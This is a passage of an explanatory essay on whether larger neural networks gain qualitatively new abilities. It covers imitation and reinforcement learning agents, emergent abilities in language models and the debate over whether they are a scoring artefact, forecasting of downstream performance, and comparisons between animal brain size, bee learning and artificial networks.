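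Someone replied that fixed parameters do not prevent learning. A network can learn from its context (the recent input it can use at one time), as GPT-3 does when its input includes a few worked examples. The critic answered that Gato's context held only about a thousand tokens, so it would soon forget what it had learned.

The critic was right about Gato. Reed and colleagues wanted it to learn new tasks from demonstrations in its context, but useful demonstrations did not fit, so they fine-tuned its parameters instead. Their choice of data may also have made learning from context harder. They kept mainly episodes in which the specialist agent scored at least 80 percent of its best, and cut them into short pieces. The training data therefore contained a lot of skilled behaviour but very little of an agent improving.

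Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate the whole learning history of other agents, from first attempts to mastery (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*). The network then improved at new tasks by trial and error with its parameters fixed. So a network trained by imitation can learn how to improve at tasks, as well as specific skills, provided the recordings show agents improving and its context is long enough to capture that improvement.

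The demonstrations also don't set a strict upper limit on performance. In simulated and real block stacking, Gato matched the agent that supplied its demonstrations after 10 extra episodes and outperformed it after 100 to 1,000. That is still far from inventing a strategy that no teacher had. The difference matters for the 2021 question because the XLand agents had to find out for themselves what earned points. If an imitator improves with size, that shows how well a large network absorbs behaviour that someone or something else has already discovered.

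### Reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers later used AlphaStar's order of training, first imitation and then reward, to apply reinforcement learning to much larger networks. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning on GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, rewarding answers that a second network predicted people would prefer. In 2025 DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, to produce R1-Zero. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's single-attempt success rate on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

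The table compares these models with the earlier agents. The last column uses the lower estimate for a whole mouse brain.

| System | Total parameters | What it learned from before its main reward training | Compared with a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 139 million | Human games | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Five | 159 million | Nothing | 0.1% |
| AdA | 533 million | A smaller agent | 0.4% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | Text and human-written answers | 125% |
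| R1-Zero | 671 billion | Text | 479% |

Pretraining lets a network succeed often enough at the start to learn from rewards. Suppose a network chooses each token from 100,000 options and the answer to a problem is three tokens long. With random parameters, it would produce the answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that is right 15 percent of the time gets a reward about once in seven attempts.

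The same approach works for agents that act in simulated worlds. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a model, pretrained on text and images, that its developers adapted to video games, robot control and the use of apps. Imitation alone made it capable but poor at recovering from its own mistakes, because expert demonstrations contain few mistakes. The developers therefore added trial and error in simulators. In rooms it had never seen, the agent successfully picked up objects 83 percent of the time, more often than an agent trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's internal state.

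### Can this stage be forecast?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested how predictable the reward stage is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, the score starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent, B is 1 and M is 10,000 hours. The score is then 40 percent after 10,000 hours, 56 after 100,000 and just under 60 after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than four points.

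The curve the team fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters predicted the second half well. The team also found that many details of the training method change how quickly a model approaches its ceiling but hardly change the ceiling. Some choices do change it, so a method that leads early in training may still finish behind.

A successful forecast of this kind covers one model, one method and problems similar to those in training, over a doubling of compute. It does not predict the maximum performance of a larger model that nobody has started to train.

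Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) varied size directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using models from one family with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same amount of reward training in mathematics, and the results fit a power law. But the advantage of extra size shrank as the models grew, and the largest had only half as many parameters as the mouse-sized network.

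The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of earlier learning in these experiments. A model with 72 billion parameters starts its reward training better at language and mathematics than one with half a billion, because it learned more from its text. If it then gains more from rewards, the reason may be the extra parameters or the knowledge already stored in them. The experiment that people imagined in 2021 would separate the two, because every network would start with random parameters and learn from reward in worlds like XLand. AdA came closer to that than any language model has, but its largest version had about 1/260 of the parameters of a mouse-sized network, and without a teacher it did worse than a much smaller version.

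## Does a predictable score mean predictable new abilities?

Researchers can forecast a language model's loss almost exactly without knowing which tasks the model will be able to do. They have forecast scores on particular tasks using models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but mainly on tasks that the small models could already do occasionally or with help. When the small models do no better than guessing, ordinary forecasts can be badly wrong.

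Anyone who asks whether a larger network would be "qualitatively" more intelligent needs a test that could come out either way. The larger network might succeed at a task on which smaller ones scored at chance, such as 25 percent on questions with four options. It might solve a task with a strategy that no smaller network used, as an XLand agent would if it built a ramp to cross the chasm. Or it might perform an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

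Each test compares networks of different sizes, so whether an ability counts as new depends as much on the comparison as on the ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had only ever used large models, we would never have found out whether small ones could do the same things.

### What GPT-3 learned from examples

GPT-3 became famous for learning from a few examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight networks with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each task, they typically put 10 to 100 solved examples into the network's input, added an unsolved one and let the network continue the text. They called this in-context learning. It leaves the parameters fixed, whereas the usual method at the time was to train the network further on thousands of examples of each task.

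In one task, the network had to remove stray symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples it was given, and more steeply in larger networks. Across 42 benchmarks, the average score without examples rose steadily with network size, and the average score with examples rose faster. On a set of trivia questions, the largest network scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. The last score beat every earlier system that answered from memory, including those trained specifically for such questions.

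This convinced many people that size alone brings new abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. GPT-3 trained on 570 gigabytes of text and its predecessor GPT-2 on 40, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. The eight networks in the 2020 study allow a better comparison because they all trained on the same amount of text.

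Across those eight models, Brown and colleagues found that performance improved relatively smoothly on most tasks. Much of the impression of a leap came from comparing GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, directly with GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 also did poorly on some tests, including several on reading comprehension.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Performance on other tasks seemed to improve much less smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' trend. They collected dozens of cases from earlier work. The table lists some of them, with the model size at which each ability appeared, expressed as a share of the lower estimate of 140 billion synapses in a mouse's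 brain.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Share of a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 9% |
| Doing better at maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 49% |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 125% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 125% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 200% |
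| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 386% |

These sizes are not fixed thresholds. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the ability to do four-digit addition could have appeared anywhere in that gap. Chinchilla beat chance on the exam questions (MMLU) with 70 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA later outscored GPT-3 on the same exam. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attribute LLaMA's result to more and better-filtered training text. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears depends on factors such as the amount and quality of training data.

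The last row of the table shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger Google model without that change, later did better than chance. GPT-3's developers could not tell from a mouse-sized network that a larger one would overcome the problem.

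### When every step has to be right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the network gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

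| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

Accuracy per step rises evenly from 0.80 to 0.95, and the number of mistakes falls evenly from four to one. But success on the whole task rises from about 1 percent to 36 percent, with most of the increase at the end. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A network with a 1.2 percent success rate has nearly a one-in-three chance of solving none of 100 problems, and an observer who sees a score of zero may conclude that the network lacks the ability.

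Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test problems, even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent.

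They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed cases. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the network to give the correct option the highest probability. For LaMDA, another Google model family, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities the network gave the options were from the truth. The team also deliberately produced jumps in networks trained on images by choosing a strict enough measure.

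This is strong evidence against the idea that something in the network changes abruptly at a certain size, but weaker evidence against new abilities in the everyday sense. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and an agent that builds most of a ramp still can't get out of the chasm. If we care about finished tasks, going from 1 to 36 percent is a big change even if its causes are gradual. The reply matters most for forecasting, because someone who had measured the steps could have predicted the change.

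### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose accuracy was near chance. But they pointed out that many jumps occur in classification tasks, where the answer doesn't depend on a chain of correct steps, and that the improving loss did not show at what model size accuracy would jump.

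Du and colleagues looked for jumps in performance that would remain under better scoring. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. That figure is specific to their mixture of English and Chinese text, so it can't be compared with the losses that Hoffmann's formula gives for models the size of a bee or mouse brain.

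For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with a smooth measure, the probability that the model gave the correct option. The turning point remained, but the Brier score had begun to improve earlier. They reply that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task, and a simple example supports this. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 25 percent and puts the other 75 percent on a single wrong option. Its Brier score is 1.125, where lower is better. If it spreads the 75 percent evenly over the three wrong options, the score improves to 0.75, although the model is now just guessing. Whether this happened in LaMDA is unknown, but the possibility makes the disappearance of jumps under the Brier score less conclusive.

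Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can also cause jumps. Two training runs can differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. A study that trains one network per size, as most scaling studies do, would show a sudden jump if one network fell into the weaker group and the next size up fell into the stronger one, and a smooth trend if both fell into the same group.

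The split remained when they scored networks by their loss on the worst digit instead of by exact answers, so strict scoring did not cause it. They also found a real minimum size. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, while some networks succeeded once they had three layers. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would have placed the threshold there.

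Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so the team took two small ones, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their last layer with random numbers, and retrained each 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10 percent exam questions, the smaller model's runs split into a group that recovered and a group that failed, while the larger model recovered every time. The two groups differed mostly in whether they answered in multiple-choice form. The failing runs did not, so they scored near zero, well below guessing. Part of the apparent gain in exam knowledge may therefore be the model learning how to format its answers.

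*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute a range of jumps simply to larger models getting better at using examples in their input and, after extra training, at following instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises anyone who suspects a new ability to remove the examples, vary the wording, and look for a change inside the network that comes before the change in score.

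Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the best-known jumps in ability, those in GPT-3's arithmetic, came from the way the answers were scored. Their critics have shown that scoring does not explain every jump, but the few remaining cases come from two exams, some toy problems and a pair of partly rebuilt small models. None of this work found an ability that appears at mouse size and leaves no trace in smaller models under any measure. It would be difficult to prove that such an ability exists, since somebody could always propose another measure.

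### Forecasts made in advance

If small models do contain traces of later abilities, forecasters should be able to use them. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of how often the model would write a working program for problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded it before GPT-4 finished training.

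The forecast relied on a smooth measure. For each problem, OpenAI estimated the pass rate, the share of attempts that work, and took its logarithm. On this scale, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as much as going from 10 percent to 100 percent. The average over problems then followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI sorted the problems into six levels of difficulty and plotted the forecast for one level, where it was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for the other levels were almost as accurate, except for the easiest level, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

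The method only works on problems that small models solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most visible. It also mentions that larger models had been doing worse on a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

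van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a signal from models that score zero: give them help. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words blanked out. In another, it sees only the first part of the solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. The team fits one S-shaped curve to small models at every level of help, then uses the curve to work out how a large model would do with none.

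They tried it on the series of models that includes Marin's 25-billion-parameter network, whose loss Marin had forecast to within 0.2 percent. That network solved 25.9 percent of a set of school maths problems. An ordinary forecast from models with at most a thousandth of its compute was 13 points too low, or about half the true score. Adding models with up to a tenth of its compute hardly helped, because scores in the series stay close to zero until about that point. With hints, the forecast from the small models alone was within 3 points. Across several model families and three sets of problems, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

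The forecast that came within 3 points used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the small model writes. The other two kinds need only the written solution. All three kinds use a solution, so they work for tasks that someone has thought of and can already solve.

Other forecasting methods use data from many models. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues inferred an underlying measure of capability from public models' benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists this approach among several whose assumptions often fail in practice. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small network on the training histories of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new model's training, the network forecast accuracy on 66 tasks over the remaining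 four fifths with an average error of 2.0 points. The usual formula was off by 3.6 points, even though it was given the model's true later loss. The network was also more accurate than the formula on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a design absent from its training data.

Its advantage came partly from using the loss on individual tokens rather than the average, which fits the finding that an ability may show up in the loss on only a few tokens. The low errors somewhat overstate how well it predicts. On MMLU its error was 2.0 points, but always guessing the average score from its training data gave an error of only 3.9, presumably because models this small score close to chance. A developer would also have to pay for a fifth of a mouse-sized training run before getting a forecast.

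### How often the trend is usable

Successful forecasts are easier to publish than failed ones, so a count across all the tasks in a collection is more informative than individual successes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a straight line against a transformed loss on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or fell as the models improved.

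Not all of the other 61 percent are failed forecasts. Lourie and colleagues counted only tasks that closely fit one type of law, so a task that follows a clean S-shaped curve counts as irregular. Some irregularities also come from how the experiment was set up. One set of models showed no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions because their losses were too similar, while a set with a wider range of losses did show one. Results on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, after changes as minor as the number of answer options. These details matter because forecasters cannot yet identify the unreliable tasks beforehand.

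Researchers also disagree about how well loss predicts a model's abilities. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss did equally well on their 12 benchmarks, whatever their size, and *Small-Scale Experiments* describes this pattern as general, even for abilities that are hard to foresee. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2023 result in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in performance. Differences in training may explain much of the conflict, since Du's models all used the same text and design. Lourie and colleagues found that when training texts differ, the choice of text for measuring loss can change which model seems to have the better trend.

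### From bee-sized to mouse-sized

A forecaster who has only bee-sized language models, with about a billion parameters, would have to predict across a 20,000-fold increase in compute to say what a mouse-sized one will do, if both sizes are trained at 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI's coding forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase. To predict the mouse-sized model across that range, the forecaster would need a model with about 4.5 billion parameters. The maths forecast with hints also covered a 1,000-fold increase, from models with no more compute than a bee-sized one to a network with about a sixth as many parameters as the mouse-sized one.

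Within those limits, the forecaster could have foreseen much of this. The smaller GPT-3 models already showed steady gains from examples in the input. They also showed progress on four-digit addition to anyone who used enough test problems or counted correct digits. Exam questions would have been harder to forecast, because bee-sized models trained in the ordinary way score at chance. Du's results tie the turning point to loss rather than size, so a forecaster could have trained one of these models for much longer and checked whether its score rose above chance. Hints might also have worked.

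Some experiments on bee-sized models would have misled researchers about what works in larger ones. In the cases that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only models with about 60 billion parameters or more. One method of training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse. A sensible researcher with only small models would have dropped both ideas, but both became standard in large ones. There was also some evidence that small models could benefit from similar training. A 40-million-parameter model already did better at long addition after training on written-out steps, and another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

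All of these forecasts also start from a named task with a known answer. A forecaster can estimate how well a mouse-sized model will add or write programs, but not what else it will be able to do. People later use examples to set tasks that pretraining did not explicitly include, and Wei and colleagues think that probably nobody knows the full range of these tasks. A forecast Elo rating for a game-playing agent is even less informative, because it does not concern any particular task.

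## Does brain size predict intelligence in animals, and do artificial networks of the same size match them?

Brain size predicts some abilities among related animals, but predicts them poorly across distantly related groups. Jackdaws, whose brains are about a ninetieth the size of a gorilla's, score higher than gorillas on a common test of self-restraint. Artificial networks also differ in ability from animals with brains of the same size. A network much smaller than a bee's brain can sort pictures more accurately than a bee. Some of the leading language models of 2024 did worse than schoolchildren in a simulated arena built to test the abilities of animals.

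### Reaching around a transparent tube

In the largest experiment on brain size and behaviour, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swap in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it bumps into the front, where it can see the food, instead of going round to an end. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food under one cup, then watches someone move it to another. Squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the first cup, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014).

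Across all the species, brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to the body did, but only seven of the species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 25 birds of three more species in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The table compares their results with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Trials passed | Brain volume (cm³) |
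|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, and both species passed every trial. Even between close relatives, the species with the larger brain can do worse, as the wolf did compared with the coyote. Among the ten bird species tested in the two studies, though, larger brains correlated with higher scores. Size may therefore matter more among brains with the same basic structure.

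Some of the failures may have had little to do with self-restraint. Four of MacLean's bird species improved over their ten trials, which Kabadayi and colleagues take as a sign that the birds were still learning what a transparent surface is. Their own birds had all met such surfaces before. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet they did badly enough with the tube to prompt a paper called *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*

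Cats' scores on this test depend heavily on the tube. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested eight pet cats with four versions of it. The cats passed 98.75 percent of trials with a large glass tube, behind only chimpanzees, orangutans and ravens, but 73.75 percent with a small plastic one, below wolves. They could put their heads into the large tubes but had to reach into the small ones with a paw. In a second experiment, with a flat transparent screen, they succeeded 98.57 percent of the time when the food was 9 centimetres behind the screen, but only 47 to 63 percent of the time when it touched the screen. The cats' brains were the same size throughout, so the apparatus can move a species from near the top of the ranking to well down it.

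Even a well-designed cylinder task measures something narrow. The animal only has to hold back a movement, and Kabadayi and colleagues object to calling this self-control, which usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, checked whether such tests measure a single ability. Seven primate species had taken five of the tests, and the scores fell into two separate groups. When Dunbar and Shultz compared these groups with three other tests, including MacLean's two, only one of the ten pairings correlated significantly. With so few species, a real link could easily go unnoticed, but the result gives no reason to treat a cylinder-task score as a measure of general intelligence.

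### Neurons instead of volume

The crows' abilities are less surprising if we count neurons instead of measuring brain volume. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of those neurons is in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to a mammal's cortex. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

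This also fits behaviour outside the cylinder task. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey of birds which found that species with more neurons in the pallium invent new behaviours more often. However, EarthSky (2016) reports that Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist behind many of these counts, acknowledges that the link between neuron count and intelligence has not been firmly established.

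An animal's total neuron count can be a poor guide to its intelligence, depending on where the neurons are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a person's. If the total determined intelligence, elephants should be far more intelligent than people. But 251 billion of those neurons were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

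An artificial network's parameter count is like the elephant's total neuron count in that both include every part, whatever its function.

### Did larger brains need a new design?

If evolution produced human intelligence mainly by enlarging an existing kind of brain, that would be encouraging for anyone hoping to do the same with artificial networks. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts support a version of this view. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected split of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain. Only its total number of neurons stands out. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

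Primate brains scale differently from mouse brains. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so each increase in volume adds fewer neurons. Primates are largely an exception. The evidence that humans are ordinary primates therefore leaves open whether something important changed between the small early mammals and the first primates.

Dunbar and Shultz think an important change came later, among the primates. They build on a proposal by the neuroscientists Richard Passingham and Steven Wise, who tie self-control to the frontal pole, an area at the front of the brain that only monkeys, apes and humans have. In MacLean's A-not-B results, only species with a frontal pole did clearly better than chance, and only among them did a larger brain go with a better score. Experiments on macaques also support this view. After researchers damaged a part of the cortex that includes the frontal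 pole, the monkeys could no longer adjust to a change in rewards after a single trial, and learned slowly from repetition instead.

The lesion experiments are more convincing evidence than the A-not-B comparison, because they test what the tissue does. The A-not-B comparison is weak because each animal had only one trial, and choosing the middle cup, which had never held food, counted as a failure of restraint. Kabadayi and colleagues also point to a study in which New Caledonian crows did much better at the task after training in following human hands, so an animal that fails may not have watched the hand.

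The bird pallium has no six-layered sheet like the mammalian cortex, and its neurons sit in clusters. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, concludes that birds and mammals increased their numbers of neurons independently. Both arrangements produced clever animals, which suggests that several designs can work, given enough neurons, and makes it harder to say which parts of the design matter.

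The differences may be smaller than they look, however. *NSF Workshop Report* notes evidence of layers and columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes a relay between the forebrain and cerebellum that is unusually large in parrots, but not in other birds, and similar to a pathway in primates. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Parrot brains changed their proportions as they grew, so neither size nor proportions can fully account for parrots' intelligence.

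In an online debate about human and mouse brains, one participant compared scaling up a brain to running a website for a thousand times as many users. Engineers would have to make many changes, but mundane ones, and we would still call the result the same website scaled up unless they had to write a thousand new services. Another participant replied that engineers can scale a website this way because they understand how its parts fit together. Training doesn't follow such a plan, and developers usually train a bigger network from scratch instead of enlarging a finished one.

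Neuron counts can't settle that debate, because two brains could have the same number of cells in the same regions and still be wired quite differently. The lesion studies can't settle it either. They show that macaques need a particular area, but an area can begin as extra ordinary tissue and take on a new function later.

### Why comparing species cannot isolate size

Comparing species cannot isolate the effect of brain size, because species always differ in other ways. A crow and a gerbil also differ in eyesight, diet and how calmly they behave near an experimenter. A species whose way of life rewards intelligence may evolve a larger brain and better wiring at the same time, and we would then attribute the effects of both to size. Related species also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The great apes all did well with the tube, but they inherited their large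 brains from common ancestors, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to separate the effect of neuron count from that of brain design by comparing birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons. The blue-and-yellow macaw and the squirrel monkey each have over 3 billion, and the grey parrot and the owl monkey have about half as many. The researchers collected reports of how each animal behaves in the wild, removed clues to the kind of animal where they could, and asked 83 people to judge which behaviour was more intelligent.

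People rated the two animals with more neurons higher overall, mainly because those animals use tools. They rated neither the birds nor the primates higher as a group. The result agrees with the idea that the number of neurons matters more than their layout, but it covers only four animals, depends largely on tool use, and reflects the opinions of people recruited mostly online.

Comparing individuals within a species avoids some of these problems, but brain size still did not indicate neuron count among the adult male mice in Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, because mice with more neurons also had smaller cells. Correcting brain volume for body size does not make it a reliable predictor of intelligence either. By that measure, the human brain is about seven times as large as that of a typical mammal of the same body size, but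 *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the measure fails to explain how capuchins compare with gorillas.

Researchers can train eight sizes of one network design on the same text, as GPT-3's developers did, but zoologists can't do the equivalent with animals. The evidence on the effect of size is therefore much clearer for networks than for animals, and we can't use the animal evidence to predict how well a particular network will do. The remaining way to compare them is to give an animal and a network the same task.

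### Bees and small circuits

Bees make a good test because they learn difficult visual tasks with few neurons. They can tell human faces apart and learn to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's. They also grasp abstract relations and solve counting tasks, though bumblebees count by inspecting the items one at a time.

*A neuromorphic model of active vision* shows how movement may make up for a small brain. Its simulated eye has 75 by 75 light sensors, with only 925 neurons between the eye and the part that learns. The model scans a pattern from side to side, as a bee does in flight, and combines five overlapping glimpses into one signal. After 100 exposures to each symbol, simulated bees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and the model handled several other patterns used in experiments on real bees. The model is deliberately simplified and the patterns are easy,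 but a bee that can choose where to look may need a smaller network than one that has to take in the whole picture at once.

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more direct comparison in a forum post, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, published under the name guicost. Shor wanted to check a claim from a forecast of advanced AI that vision networks are about as capable as bees when they use a similar amount of computation.

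The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze past a sample picture, then faced four more: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Sugar water lay behind the one that matched the sample. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to pick the identical picture. The researchers then replaced the four pictures with new ones, so a bee shown one landscape had to choose a different landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent.

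Nobody had trained the bees to sort by category, which makes the result more impressive. They did no better at matching identical pictures, so poor eyesight may have held them back. Shor estimates that each picture looked to a bee like a 20-by-20-pixel image. The bees still got sugar during the test, over about 28 visits each, so a possible weakness is that they could have learned a little during it.

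Shor compared the bees with a 2019 network that sees one labelled example of each of five categories and then sorts new images of 32 by 32 pixels. The network was right 72.8 percent of the time. Shor estimates that the bees, which had four options, would have scored about 55 percent with five. The network did better, although it was the least accurate in a list of models whose best scores were about 90 percent. Its images may also have been easier to tell apart, because two of the bees' four categories were similar-looking flowers.

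### How much computation does a bee use?

Shor then estimated the computation each needed to classify one picture. The network takes about 2 × 10⁷ operations. For the bee, Shor assumed a million neurons and a billion synapses:

- Passing signals across the synapses takes about 3 × 10⁹ operations a second, and working out when each neuron should fire takes another 10¹⁰.
- About a third of the brain, the mushroom bodies, does the relevant seeing and learning. That gives roughly 4 × 10⁹ operations a second.
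- A bee takes about five seconds to choose, so one choice costs 2 × 10¹⁰ operations.

By this estimate, the network needed a thousandth of the bee's computation. Networks of its type also have only around 12 million parameters, about 1 percent of Shor's figure for the bee's synapses.

The thousandfold figure is very uncertain. The five seconds is a guess. Over three quarters of the bee's total comes from the computation that determines when neurons fire, which Shor took from estimates for human neurons that range from 100 to a million operations per neuron per second. Shor regards a thousandfold gap as comparable to the uncertainty in the biological figures.

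Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the discussion below the post. The network was built for this one task, while a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. The bee can probably also handle a wider range of images, and it may sometimes recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere because it wants to do something else. Shah roughly guessed that these points should cut the network's advantage by a factor of 50, from 1,000 to 20.

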